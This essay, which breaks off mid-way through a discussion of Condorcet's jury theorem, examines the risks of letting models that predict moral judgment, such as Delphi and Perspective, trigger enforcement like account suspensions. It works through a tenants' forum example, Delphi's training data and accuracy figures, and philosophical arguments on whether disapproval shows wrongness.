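# Risks of Using Models That Predict Moral Judgment to Enforce Norms

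## Moral prediction, enforcement, and the argument from one to the other

A moral prediction model is a machine-learning model trained to output the judgment that a given group of people would make about an act. Given a description of the act, or a comment from a website, the model returns a verdict such as "it's rude" or a number for how likely people are to object. Some models come from research on everyday morality, such as Delphi, which predicts what people in the United States would say about a situation described in a sentence or two. Others are used to moderate online discussion. Perspective, which Google's Jigsaw unit developed and runs, scores comments for "toxicity". Perspective may close soon. Moderation API, a competing vendor that offers the same kinds of score, gives the closing date as December 31 in *Perspective API ends Dec 31. Here is the drop-in alternative*.

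An enforcement controller is a system whose output directly triggers or blocks an action, such as a veto, a removal, a ban or a report. A developer can connect a moral prediction model to an enforcement controller with a few lines of code, but the model's output is only a prediction of what people think. Justifying a ban also requires claims about right and wrong, rules, punishment and who may impose it.

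### What people think is wrong, and what is wrong

Descriptive ethics studies what moral beliefs people hold, while normative (or prescriptive) ethics studies how people should act. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced Delphi, illustrates the difference with the sentences "people think abandoning babies is bad" and "abandoning babies is bad". A good survey can establish the first, but it can establish the second only with a further argument for why opinion should count as evidence. The two claims are easy to confuse because nearly everyone accepts both. The difference is obvious between "people in this town think divorce is shameful" and "divorce is shameful".

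The word "morality" has the same two senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* explains that it can refer descriptively to a code of conduct that a society or group puts forward, or that an individual accepts. Used normatively, it refers to the code that all rational people would put forward under specified conditions. The entry compares this to the difference between what people regard as food and what they would regard as food if they were rational and fully informed. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Morality* distinguishes what people judge to be good or bad from what actually is. Philosophy of law has a related distinction between positive morality, the moral opinions a society actually holds, sound or not, and critical morality, the principles for judging those opinions.

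A second distinction, between descriptive and injunctive norms, falls entirely on the descriptive side. A descriptive norm is what most people in a group do, and an injunctive norm is what most of them approve or disapprove of. The two can conflict, as when most tenants in a block of flats leave their bicycles in the hallway but most also disapprove of it. They also influence each other. Jiang and colleagues note that people are more likely to say others should avoid an act if they believe most people do try to avoid it.

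The term "descriptive norms" is often used loosely to cover both what people commonly do and what they approve of. The Delphi paper says that it uses "descriptive norm representations", but its annotators supplied judgments such as "it's rude" and "it's okay", which express disapproval and approval. Strictly speaking, those judgments are evidence of injunctive norms. The paper's "descriptive" means that the researchers record what people think without endorsing it. An enforcement controller will flag unusual behavior if its model has learned what is common, and unpopular behavior if its model has learned what people disapprove of. In neither case has the model thereby learned to identify behavior that is wrong.

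### From a rating to a suspension

In a hypothetical case, the residents of a large housing estate use an online forum to sell furniture, report broken lifts and argue about service charges. The company that manages the estate for the landlord also runs the forum. Tired of the quarrels, it uses a model to predict which comments members will find offensive, and lets the model suspend accounts.

The company first collects judgments by showing thousands of old comments to members who volunteer and asking whether each comment is offensive. The answers depend on who volunteers and how the question is worded. Members will disagree, and someone has to decide how to record the disagreement. If the company takes a majority vote, a comment that six members in ten found offensive gets the same label as one that offended all ten. The label doesn't show that four members saw nothing wrong, which would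 give an operator a reason to hesitate. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, argues that people who evaluate generative AI should capture distributions of values rather than single verdicts, and the same advice applies to training labels.

Engineers then train the model by adjusting it until its outputs match the labels on most of those comments, and test it on comments they held back. The finished model scores each new comment, usually between 0 and 1, based on its resemblance to old ones. Perspective's score estimates the probability that a reader would perceive the comment as toxic. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and likely to make someone leave a discussion. The score is easy to misread as a measure of how bad the comment is, but a mild sneer that every reader recognises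 can score higher than a veiled threat that half of them miss.

Then the company sets a threshold, the score above which the system acts. A little arithmetic shows what goes into that choice. Suppose the score *s* really is the probability that a comment is one the company ought to act on. Let *a* be the harm of suspending someone over an acceptable comment, and *b* the harm of leaving a bad comment unpunished. Suspending does less expected harm than doing nothing when

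(1 − *s*) × *a* < *s* × *b*, that is, when *s* > *a* / (*a* + *b*).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold should be 0.5. If a wrongful suspension is nine times as bad as a missed offence, it should be 0.9. The members' ratings don't supply *a* or *b*, so the company has to decide how much a wrongful suspension matters. A higher threshold produces fewer false positives (acceptable acts that the system treats as violations) but leaves more offensive comments up. The calculation also assumes that every comment members find offensive deserves a suspension. The ratings show how likely members are to find a comment offensive, but the formula requires the probability that the company ought to act on it.

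In the last step, the company chose which action the number would trigger. It did not use the model to make this choice, and it could have picked a warning, a delay or a note to a moderator instead of suspension.

### Informing, restraining, and acting against people

One score can serve different purposes. The mildest is to inform a person who then decides. Perspective API lists three such uses: giving feedback to commenters, helping moderators review comments and helping readers filter them. A real plugin from Discourse, which makes forum software, comes close to the tenants' case. It can prompt authors to confirm that they want to post a potentially toxic comment and flag posts for moderators to review. The forum's administrators can adjust the threshold, which is fairly high by default, and extend the scanning to private messages.

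Developers can also use a score to restrain a machine's own acts. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, a later paper on Delphi, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) had one model propose sentences for a short story and used Delphi's judgments to select the most morally positive ones. The system blocked only its own output, so nobody lost an account or a reputation when Delphi misjudged a sentence.

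A system that enforces norms acts against people by removing what they wrote, shutting them out, or reporting them to a landlord, an employer or the police. Rieder and Skop's *The fabrics of machine moderation* links the growing use of automated moderation to the massive growth in online expression, which human moderators struggle to keep up with. Yet an early, undated page from Conversation AI, the project behind Perspective, advised against using the tool's scores for automated moderation because "the models make too many errors". Models have improved a great deal since then, but greater accuracy answers only that objection, not objections to enforcement that have nothing to do with accuracy.

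The line between informing and acting is less clear in practice than on paper. A moderator who approves all five hundred flags she receives each day is part of the enforcement controller, whatever her job title. Her review keeps informing separate from acting only if she would notice a bad flag and has the time and power to reject it.

### The six premises

An operator who lets a moral prediction suspend accounts relies, knowingly or not, on an argument of this shape:

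1. Accuracy: the model correctly predicts what a population judges unacceptable.
2. Wrongness: what that population judges unacceptable is wrong, or breaks a norm that binds the person who did it.
3. Violation: such a judgment can stand in for a finding that the person broke an enforceable rule.
4. Stability: acting on the predictions does not spoil them.
5. Coercion: it is permissible to prevent or punish acts of this kind.
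6. Authority: this operator, using this system, is entitled to do so.

Conclusion: the operator may enforce the model's output.

Researchers mostly measure Accuracy. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the ethical competence of large language models, and found that the tests focus on whether a model can match human judgments on carefully curated scenarios. They also note that people increasingly deploy these models as moral advisers and as agents that make ethical decisions on their own. A single percentage understates how hard even Accuracy is to satisfy, because members of a population differ in their judgments. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* reports that tuning toxicity classifiers such as Perspective to individual users can improve their accuracy by 86% on average, which suggests that a score for the whole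 group can be a poor guide to what a particular member objects to.

The step from Accuracy to Wrongness goes from descriptive to normative ethics. Jiang and colleagues, who built Delphi, declined to take it. They write that claiming everyone should abide by the dominant opinions Delphi registers "requires additional arguments", and they offer none. Wrongness has a second part because a norm can bind someone even if the act isn't wrong in itself, as with a rule about which evening the tenants may use the common room. But a norm binds particular people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone outside a group can accept a correct account of that group's morality without anything following about how she should behave. Ethical relativists, who hold that the only moralities are the actual ones of societies and individuals, still have to say whose morality applies to her.

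Finding a violation means deciding that someone has broken a stated rule, which is different from judging that an act is bad. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, law differs from morality in having explicit written rules, penalties, and officials who interpret the rules and apply the penalties. A score for offensiveness comes with none of these. An operator can make the score relevant to whether a rule was broken by publishing a rule against "anything most members would find offensive", but members can't apply that rule to their own comments without guessing at one another's reactions.

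The Stability premise rules out a feedback loop in which enforcement changes the data used for later predictions. Coercion has to be a separate premise because many acts are wrong even though no one has the right to punish them, such as ignoring a sister's birthday out of spite. Authority doesn't follow from the other five premises, because being right doesn't give someone legitimate authority, which is the standing to issue and enforce directives that others have reason to obey. A neighbour may be right that a car is parked illegally and that the driver deserves a fine, without having any standing to collect it.

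The argument needs all six premises to be true, so moderate doubts about each add up. Someone who gives each premise a probability of 0.9 and treats them as independent should give all six together a probability of only about 0.53. Real doubts are seldom independent, so this figure is only an illustration. But the example shows why checking the premises one at a time and finding each probably true is not enough to accept them all together.

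A human moderator who bans people on a hunch about what the members will dislike relies on the same six premises, and may well be less consistent than a model. A particular suspension can also be right even if one of the premises is false. If a moderator reads a comment, finds the rule it breaks and suspends the author for that, the suspension is based on her finding, and she used the score only to choose which comment to read.

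### How each premise could fail on the tenants' forum

Accuracy fails if most of the volunteers who rated comments were older residents, so the model marks the younger tenants' ordinary teasing as offensive. Wrongness fails if a tenant rightly calls her neighbours' campaign to keep a refugee family out of the building bigoted, and most members are offended. Violation fails if the forum's rules prohibit threats, personal abuse and advertising, and a man calls the estate's war memorial an eyesore, which upsets nearly everybody but breaks no rule. Stability fails if blunt members stop posting after the first suspensions, and those who remain get used to milder talk and start rating as offensive comments they would once have ignored, so that the next model learns a stricter standard from them. Coercion fails if a sarcastic remark breaks a rule on courtesy, but the penalty cuts its author off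 from the only place where the company announces repairs. Authority fails if the company, which answers to the landlord, uses its control of the forum to silence tenants who are organising against a rent increase.

All six could also hold. Suppose the tenants own the forum and elect a committee to run it, and the committee publishes a rule against threats. It checks the model against old comments and finds that nearly everything scoring above 0.98 was a threat, so it lets the system hide comments above that score and mute their authors until morning. A committee member then reads each hidden comment. The author can see the comment and the rule, and can have the decision reversed. This gives the arrangement contestability, the ability of an affected person to learn the reason for a decision and have it changed. The committee also keeps collecting new ratings of both hidden and visible comments,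 and compares them with the old ones to see whether the members' standards are drifting. Under these rules, a tenant who posts a threat at night has little reason to complain, and the system hides the threat without the neighbour having to wait for a moderator.

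## What moral prediction models learn and how accurate they are

Delphi is a good test of the Accuracy premise because its developers published its training data, its scores and long lists of its mistakes. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues first described the system in an October 2021 preprint, and a revised account appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. The scores are dated because the models they compared it with are now several generations old. Their methods are still relevant because anyone who trains a moral prediction model today faces the same choices.

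### What went into Delphi

Delphi learned from the Commonsense Norm Bank, which the researchers assembled from five existing datasets. The bank contains 1.7 million short descriptions of acts or statements about acts, nearly all paired with a judgment.

| Source | Examples | What people contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | 1,449,134 | Rules of thumb about situations from Reddit forums, an advice column and short stories |
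| Moral Stories | 144,000 | Short stories containing a moral and an immoral act |
| Scruples | 28,296 | Choices about which of two acts is less ethical |
| Social Bias Frames | 28,242 | Ratings of whether social media posts are offensive or lewd |
| ETHICS | 20,948 | Brief everyday scenarios with a verdict on each |

The total number of examples overstates how many judgments people made. Crowdworkers wrote about 292,000 rules of thumb for Social Chemistry, and software turned them into roughly five times as many examples. It joined acts to the situations they came from, rephrased statements as questions and varied the grammar. It also reversed rules to produce false ones, such as changing "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" to "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", to which the right answer is "no, it is kind". These variations help a model handle different phrasings,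 but they don't add new opinions.

The developers had no direct access to the annotators of the five datasets, so they passed on the demographic information given in the original papers. Jiang and colleagues (2025) described the annotators as mainly educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. The situations also come from a narrow group. *A Word on Machine Ethics*, a critical audit of Delphi by Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), points out that the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?" supplied all or much of the material for three of the sources. Reddit's users are younger and more often male than the general population.

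The model itself started as T5-11B, a Google language model with 11 billion adjustable parameters. Three of Delphi's developers and a colleague had already trained a version of it, called UNICORN, on common-sense questions, and the Delphi team trained that version further on the Norm Bank. Talat and colleagues write out what they presume the training maximised:

Σ log p(*j* | *s*),

where *s* is the description of a situation, *j* is the judgment a person gave, and the sum runs over all the examples. In words, training adjusts the parameters until the recorded judgments become as probable as possible given the descriptions. A model that does this well approximates the result of polling the people who supplied the data. The formula has no term for whether those people were right.

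Delphi classifies an act as good, discretionary or bad and adds a short phrase such as "it's irresponsible". For a moral statement, it outputs agreement or disagreement and a short phrase. The 2021 version could also pick the more acceptable of two acts. Delphi's answers often change sensibly with the details. For example, it classifies killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

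### What the scores measured

The 2021 preprint compared Delphi with GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of the time, on Norm Bank examples held back from training. GPT-3's prompt contained either 30 worked examples or none. The last column gives the score for always choosing the most common answer. All figures are percentages.

| Task | Delphi | GPT-3, 30 examples | GPT-3, no examples | Most common answer |
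|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, discretionary or bad | 80.4 | 49.9 | 41.7 | 40.6 |
| Bad or not bad | 94.5 | 68.9 | 52.3 | 66.1 |
| Phrase that raters found plausible | 92.1 | 83.9 | – | – |
| Agree or disagree with a statement | 98.0 | 82.2 | 68.1 | 50.0 |
| More acceptable of two acts | 77.8 | 52.6 | 55.0 | 51.8 |

The preprint's abstract compares Delphi's score of 92.1% with GPT-3's 52.3%, but these scores come from different tasks. Crowdworkers rated the phrases Delphi produced, whereas software checked GPT-3's two-way classifications against the labels. The gap is just as wide when both models do the two-way task, where Delphi scored 94.5%. It shrinks to about eight points when people rate the phrases and GPT-3 is given examples.

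The 92.1% also comes from a lenient measure. Three crowdworkers judged whether each answer was plausible, and the majority decided. Jiang and colleagues note that one act can have several acceptable answers. For example, marrying your own mother can be called wrong, disgusting or illegal. A rater can therefore accept an answer she would not have chosen herself. The drop to 80.4% on the three-way task matters less for enforcement, because a system that only blocks bad acts doesn't need to tell good acts from discretionary ones.

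Delphi was less accurate on questions from other sources. The developers built a harder test of 2,160 items from questions that people had typed into Delphi's demo or that crowdworkers wanted to ask an AI system. Delphi scored 84.3% on the two-way task in this test, and raters accepted 80.6% of its phrases, compared with 75.8% for GPT-3 with examples. Even this test probably favours Delphi, because the developers based the correct answers on Delphi's output, keeping what crowdworkers accepted and correcting the rest. Where two answers would have been reasonable, Delphi's was counted as correct.

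Jiang and colleagues (2025) report that Delphi was 92.8% accurate on unseen Norm Bank items. Without examples, GPT-3 scored 60.2%, GPT-3.5 scored 79.4% and GPT-4 scored 79.5%. With examples, GPT-3 scored 82.8%. Jiang and colleagues attribute the gap to how little moral sense general models acquire without being taught. Some of it must also come from familiarity with the test, because Delphi had trained on more than a million items in the same format, and a handful of examples raised GPT-3's score by more than 22 points. Delphi reached 86.9% after training on only 0.1% of the data, about 1,400 items, which is encouraging for an operator who can run only a small survey but also suggests that most of the test consists of easy cases.

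ETHICS, the smallest of the five sources, is also a benchmark, and researchers have used models trained on it to steer game-playing agents. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues built it with sections on justice, duties, virtues, well-being and common-sense morality, each with an ordinary and a hard test. For justice, duties and virtues, the items come in groups of four or five near-identical variants, and a model gets credit only if it classifies the whole group correctly. After further training on each section, Delphi scored 95.2% on the ordinary common-sense test and 74.6% on the hard one, and 85.1% and 69.4% on the justice tests. Plain T5-11B, which had not been trained on the Norm Bank, scored 94.7% and 72.3% on common sense after the same further training. Training on the Norm Bank therefore added little on common sense, even though the Norm Bank contains some of that section's short scenarios.

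An operator can't work out from these scores alone how many of its enforcement decisions would be mistaken, because that also depends on how common bad acts are. Roughly a third of the Norm Bank's items belong to the rarer of the two classes. Suppose that only 100 of the 10,000 comments posted on the tenants' forum in a month are offensive, and that a model classifies 93% of each kind correctly. It would flag 93 offensive comments and 693 acceptable ones, so 88% of its flags would be false positives. A higher threshold for flagging would reduce that share.

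### Where Delphi goes wrong

Some of Delphi's errors come from missing knowledge about the world. It labels running a blender equally rude at 3am and 3pm, and it labels stealing a base in baseball "wrong". It outputs "it's normal" for greeting a friend in Korea with a kiss on the cheek, and for eating with the left hand in India, where many people consider that unclean.

In other cases, the model's two outputs, a class and a phrase, contradict each other. The 2021 version gave the class "bad" and the phrase "it's okay" for both running a red light when in a hurry and stealing money out of boredom. For wearing pyjamas to a pyjama party, it gave "bad" and "expected". An enforcement controller that uses the class would act against the person in pyjamas, and one that uses the phrase would let the thief go. Neither output is reliably the better guide, so an operator can't fix the problem by choosing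 one.

Delphi's developers also tested it for bias by combining 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social identities, in sentences such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the resulting 8,094 statements, but with 6.07% of those about identities defined by wealth or class. When the developers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall rate of disagreement fell to 0.2%.

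That change suggests that the model's judgments mix what happens with what people approve of. In the 2021 tests, Delphi returned "it's not expected" for a homeless person having adequate food, clothes and housing. This accurately describes how homeless people live, but it is wrong as a report of an injunctive norm, since few of the annotators can have disapproved of homeless people eating. A landlord who used such a model to screen complaints could treat a poor tenant's unusual good fortune as misconduct.

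### Describing and prescribing

Talat and colleagues also argue that some of the training and test items aren't moral judgments. Delphi calls drinking soy milk "bad" for someone with a soy allergy, which is health advice, and says a Mormon shouldn't drink coffee, which reports a religious rule. Similarly, "Should I do my homework?" can be about the speaker's goals, her desires or the rules she is under, and only the last of these could be a moral question. Delphi's developers chose this breadth deliberately, and in 2025 they cited work in moral psychology that finds no coherent line between moral norms and social conventions. The breadth is defensible for studying everyday opinion, but it makes the label "bad" a poor basis for penalties, since the label covers cruelty, bad manners and health risks.

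The audit's second criticism is that Delphi has too little context. Its input is only a snippet of text, often without a subject, and people's moral choices can change with how a situation is presented. Talat and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants resolved dilemmas differently in virtual reality than on paper. Text can also be ambiguous. In one of Delphi's examples, "stabbing someone with a cheeseburger", the cheeseburger could be the weapon or something the victim has.

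The most far-reaching claim by Talat, Blix and colleagues is that a model which generates moral judgments "cannot avoid creating and reinforcing norms". They reason that a moral judgment prescribes how things ought to be. Delphi produces one for any input, including situations that none of its annotators considered, so its outputs are prescriptions whatever its developers intended. The peer-reviewed version, *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022), extends the criticism to automated moral judgment in general.

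Jiang and colleagues answered that Delphi only describes people's judgments and doesn't endorse them. In their 2025 paper, they also cite the critique as an example of the view that moral disagreement makes the project a "fool's errand", and reply with evidence from law, anthropology and psychology that moral systems have a good deal in common. This answers only part of the objection. Talat and colleagues were mainly concerned that a model fitted to past answers leaves out the arguments through which a society revises its morality. This concern would apply even to a society that agreed on nearly everything.

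Both sides of the dispute over whether Delphi describes or prescribes moral judgments are partly right. Predicting a judgment doesn't require endorsing it, just as a pollster can report that 70% of respondents call an act rude without condemning the act. But Delphi's output leaves out the respondents and the percentage, and "it's rude" is what a person would say to condemn the act. Adding "according to most of our US annotators" would remove much of the difficulty. Whether such output actually strengthens existing norms is an empirical question, and the audit includes no experiment that tests it. The dispute hardly matters for enforcement, because an operator who uses the output to ban people is prescribing, even if the developers meant the model to be descriptive.

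In the human-rights test, the developers assumed that everyone should have every right and counted any disagreement as bias. If most annotators had believed that poor people have no right to property, a perfect prediction of that belief would have counted as an error. There are good reasons to want this standard, which comes from critical morality, but it doesn't measure how accurately the model predicts people's moral judgments.

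Delphi's developers collected new judgments on 78,131 questions from the model's public demo, many of them about race, gender and other identities, for a version called Delphi+. This cut the rate of disagreement with statements about human rights from 1.3% to 0.7%. Another version, Delphi-Hybrid, added ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". It splits a description into parts, collects Delphi's verdicts on the parts and on paraphrases, adds verdicts from the rules, and looks for the largest set of verdicts that don't contradict one another. A majority vote within that set gives the final answer. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on morally charged demo questions chosen because Delphi found them difficult, but fell by 2.0% on ordinary Norm Bank items.

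The developers' statements about how to use Delphi have also changed. The 2021 preprint restricted the model and demo to research and ruled out moral advice. By the time of the audit, the demo's website carried the notice "Model outputs should not be used for advice for humans." In 2025 Jiang and colleagues wrote that Delphi "certainly is not ready to serve as an authoritative guide" to everyday ethical decisions, and left it to theorists and society to debate whether a better successor might one day give advice. Their objection is now that Delphi is not ready, which better accuracy could change. They also list hate speech detection among Delphi's positive uses. With 100 training examples, Delphi beat the best comparison model by 4 to 6 percentage points on two hate speech benchmarks. Platforms use such detectors to remove posts, so Jiang and colleagues are recommending Delphi for a task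 much closer to enforcement than the advice they warn against.

### Asking a general model to predict or to decide

An operator no longer has to train a model like Delphi and can instead prompt a general-purpose language model. The wording of the prompt determines whether the operator is asking for a prediction ("would members find this offensive?") or a decision ("should this comment come down?"). *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether models respond to that difference.

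The benchmark contains 697 scenarios in hiring, housing, education, criminal justice, customer service and content moderation. Each describes two people with identical qualifications or records, one from a historically privileged group and one from a marginalised group. The researchers gave each scenario to a model twice, asking in effect "who is likely to be selected?" and "who should be selected?" Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then labelled each answer as treating the two people equally or favouring one of them. A human annotator who couldn't see these labels agreed with 98.8% of them.

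Since the two people differ only in their demographics, the researchers take equal treatment as the right answer to the "should" question. But discrimination exists, so an accurate answer to the "likely" question may have to reflect it. The benchmark's main score is the share of equal answers to "should" minus the share of equal answers to "likely". A model that always gives equal answers to "should" and never to "likely" would score +1, and one that gives them equally often to both would score 0.

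Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average, +0.55. It gave equal answers to about 79% of the "should" questions and 24% of the "likely" ones. Claude Opus 4.6 scored +0.52, Mistral Large 3 +0.42 and Qwen3-32B +0.06. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B distinguished between the two questions in some domains but not others. GPT-5.5 scored lowest, at −0.14, because it almost never predicted unequal treatment. When the two people differed in race, it predicted different outcomes in 2% of cases, compared with 82% for Opus 4.6. If a company asked GPT-5.5 how a biased committee would probably vote, the model might well describe how a fair committee should vote instead.

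The scores depend heavily on the prompt. In hiring and housing, the "should" question ended with an instruction to select one candidate, which pushed models away from equal answers. Without that instruction, GPT-5.5's average rose to +0.02. When Bhargava and colleagues deleted the word "likely" from a simplified prompt, the score of GPT-OSS 120B fell from +0.51 to +0.06. They also found that all six models favoured whichever candidate the prompt listed first when forced to choose between equally qualified ones. An operator that asks a model which of two quarrelling tenants is to blame should ask again with the order of the names reversed.

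The benchmark's "likely" question is about what an institution will do, whereas a moral prediction model forecasts what people will approve of, so the benchmark doesn't test moral prediction directly. It also doesn't check whether the forecasts are correct, and another language model wrote the scenarios, mostly for a US context. Still, the results show that an operator who prompts a model for only a prediction or only a recommendation can't assume the model will keep the two separate. Models with similar accuracy on an older test of social bias (91% to 95%) differ widely on this benchmark.

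Whether language models reason badly about morality is still in dispute in 2026, partly because the tests in Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar's survey mostly check whether a model gives the usual verdict. A model can reach that verdict through good reasoning, bad reasoning or recall of similar cases. The Accuracy premise requires only matching verdicts, not good reasoning. Reasoning becomes important when a case is unlike anything in the data, or when a suspended tenant asks why they were suspended and is entitled to the real reason.

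### What "accurate" leaves unstated

Accuracy measures how often a model's answers match those of a particular group of people, which for Delphi was mostly white, educated American crowdworkers. In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkir (2022) gave Delphi standard questionnaires about moral values and found that, despite some inconsistencies, its answers tended to mirror the principles associated with the groups who had supplied the annotations. A working prediction model should do this, but it means Delphi's 92.8% accuracy doesn't show how well it would predict the views of other groups, such as pensioners in Leeds or students in Chennai. A housing company would have to test it on its own tenants.

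The figure also comes from tests in which the researchers supplied the description of each act and everyone accepted it as true. Delphi returns "it's rude" for mowing the lawn late at night and "it's okay" if the neighbours can't hear. Both predictions may be correct, so whoever writes the description can determine the verdict by choosing which details to include. On a housing estate, the description might come from an angry neighbour who reports a tenant for drilling at midnight but leaves out that a plumber was stopping a flood. The model could correctly predict what people would think of the act as described and still be wrong about what the tenant did.

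Moral prediction models can also become outdated. Jiang and colleagues call Delphi a "neural snapshot" of its training data and warn against relying on old data to shape the future. Talat and colleagues give the examples of slavery and homophobia, which much of American society once accepted and no longer does. Manners change faster than views on such issues. A model trained on ratings from 2020 can keep its published score indefinitely, even as norms change, because the ratings in its test set are equally old.

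Accuracy scores hide disagreement when the labels record only the majority's view. Suppose the members of a tenants' forum all agree on half of the comments and split 60 to 40 over the other half. A model that always predicts the majority's view will score 100% against majority labels, but it will match a randomly chosen member's judgment only 80% of the time. On the contested comments, it will contradict four members in ten. Benchmarks often leave such cases out. ETHICS excludes divisive scenarios by design, including those about mercy killing and capital punishment.

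Talat and colleagues trace the practice of averaging people's judgments to problems where averaging works. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton reported that the average of many people's guesses at the weight of an ox was very close to its true weight. Everyone was estimating the same fact, so their errors could cancel out. When 60 members of a forum find a joke offensive and 40 don't, there may be no single fact about its offensiveness for them to estimate. In that case, the average only measures how the forum is divided.

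## Whether widespread disapproval shows that an act is wrong

If the company running the tenants' forum had a model that perfectly predicted whether most members would disapprove of a comment, the Accuracy premise would be true. The Wrongness premise would still need a separate argument, because it claims that what the members disapprove of is wrong, or breaks a norm that binds the person who did it.

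### What Hume's observation rules out

In the section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* titled *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, David Hume remarks that every writer on morality he has read slides from claims about what is the case to claims about what ought to be. Because "ought" expresses "some new relation or affirmation", he says, the writer has to explain where it came from. Earlier in the section, Hume gives the example of an oak whose seed grows into a sapling that overtops and destroys it. A child who murders a parent has the same relation to the victim, since the parent caused the child's existence and the child caused the parent's death. Nobody blames the sapling, so Hume concludes that this relation can't be what makes the murder wrong.

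"Most members disapprove of this comment" doesn't entail "this comment is wrong". Adding the premise "whatever most members disapprove of is wrong" makes the argument valid, but that premise is a moral claim, and no survey can establish it.

Hume's Law, the principle that no "ought" follows from an "is", is false in its simple form. The logician Arthur Prior showed this in 1960 with an example that Pigden (2025) retells in *Barriers to Entailment*. "Tea-drinking is common in England" entails "Tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot", since an "or" sentence is true when at least one of its parts is. If the "or" sentence is a moral claim, then a moral claim follows from a fact. If it isn't, then adding the non-moral claim "tea-drinking is not common in England" yields "all New Zealanders ought to be shot", so a moral claim follows from two non-moral ones.

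Gillian Russell's *Barriers to entailment* (2023), the book that Pigden reviews, revises the law to deal with Prior's arguments. Russell counts a set of sentences as descriptive if changing which possible worlds are ideal never changes whether the sentences are all true. She proves that descriptive premises don't entail a normative conclusion unless they guarantee it no matter which worlds are ideal. Prior's first argument falls under that exception, and his second has premises that aren't purely descriptive. Neither kind of argument helps the forum's operator show that a particular comment is wrong.

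Russell also proves that premises about the past don't entail substantive claims about the future. Pigden points out that nobody takes this to show that claims about the future are neither true nor false, so Hume's Law doesn't show that about moral claims either. Past sunrises don't entail another one tomorrow, but they are excellent evidence for it. Disapproval might similarly be evidence of wrongness without entailing it.

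Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the same gap as a difference between two tasks for a language model. One is to predict P(*j* | *q*, *π*), the distribution of judgments *j* that a population *π* would give on a moral question *q*. The other is to produce a judgment together with a valid derivation of it from the principles of a moral theory. A model can match a population's judgments without producing a valid argument for them, or derive a judgment validly from a theory that the population rejects.

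### If wrongness is disapproval by a group

Moral relativism could supply the missing premise that links disapproval to wrongness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) defines it as the view that moral judgments are true or justified only relative to the traditions, convictions or practices of a group of people. Philosophers who defend it, including Gilbert Harman, Jesse Prinz and David Wong, argue that societies have deep moral disagreements that can't all come from one side's mistakes about facts or logic.

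In *Answering Moral Skepticism*, Kagan describes a version of relativism that would suit an operator well, though he thinks there is little to be said for it. On this version, there are real facts about what a person ought to do, and the moral code her society accepts determines them. Kagan compares this to grammar. The rules of Mexican Spanish are valid because Mexican speakers largely agree on them, and it seems impossible for all the speakers together to be wrong about those rules. If morality works like this, an accurate survey of a society's moral code also shows what is right and wrong there.

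Relativism has difficulty accounting for reformers. If a society's code permits slavery, relativism seems to imply that an abolitionist who calls slavery wrong is mistaken. One of the two replies Kagan offers the relativist is that the abolitionist may be correcting a common misunderstanding of the code, just as most speakers can be mistaken about what their own grammar permits. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry similarly suggests that opponents of slavery in the United States before the Civil War could appeal to values Americans already held, but it adds that this may not explain every case of moral progress.

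This reply allows a reformer to be right, but it weakens the case for enforcing predictions. If most people can misunderstand their own code, they can disapprove of something it permits. A model trained on their verdicts about particular acts will learn their misunderstandings too. To find out what the code implies, someone would have to work out the society's basic standards and apply them, which is different from predicting people's reactions.

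Kagan's second reply is that the abolitionist's claim is false at first but becomes true if she changes enough minds. This keeps the tight link between opinion and wrongness, but it implies that slavery was permissible wherever the accepted code allowed it. Some relativists are willing to say this. Others will be more confident that slavery was wrong than they could be in any argument for relativism, and that seems a good reason to reject this version. A relativist also has to decide whose acceptance makes a code the society's own, since enslaved people lived under the code too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if the code came from an agreement in which a few members held great power over the rest, it isn't obvious that the agreement has any moral authority over the weaker members.

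People also belong to several groups at once. Kagan imagines someone who is an American, a Hindu and a member of the Mob, and asks whether she should follow the code of the largest group, the smallest or the one she identifies with most. He finds no obvious answer. It is also unclear whether a visitor should follow the code of the place she is visiting or of the place she came from. On the housing estate, a tenant might belong to a mosque, a trade union and a family whose members swear at one another affectionately. By choosing forum members as its raters, the company chooses which code to hold her to, and relativism doesn't imply that it chose correctly. Delphi's annotators were mostly American, so their judgments would at best settle what is wrong for Americans.

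Relativism also requires more agreement than a bare majority. Kagan suggests that a code holds in a society when a large enough majority accepts it, and that where there is too little consensus, the relativist may say that the act is permissible. A 60–40 split over a sarcastic joke might then mean that the joke is permissible. So even if relativism is true, a correct prediction of disapproval establishes wrongness only when the disapproval is widespread, follows from the group's basic standards, and comes from the group whose code applies to the author. If so, the operator has nearly everything the Wrongness premise requires. But an operator who relies on relativism to act against someone's account should at least know that it is a minority view.

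### Majority opinion as evidence

Someone who rejects relativism can still treat widespread disapproval as evidence. People who object to an act may have seen what it does to others, and a mistake that one of them makes may not occur to the rest. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, proved a theorem about when this reasoning works. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), it applies under these conditions:

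- A group chooses between two options by majority vote, and one option is correct regardless of how the group votes.
- Every member has the same probability *p* of choosing correctly, and *p* is greater than 1/2.
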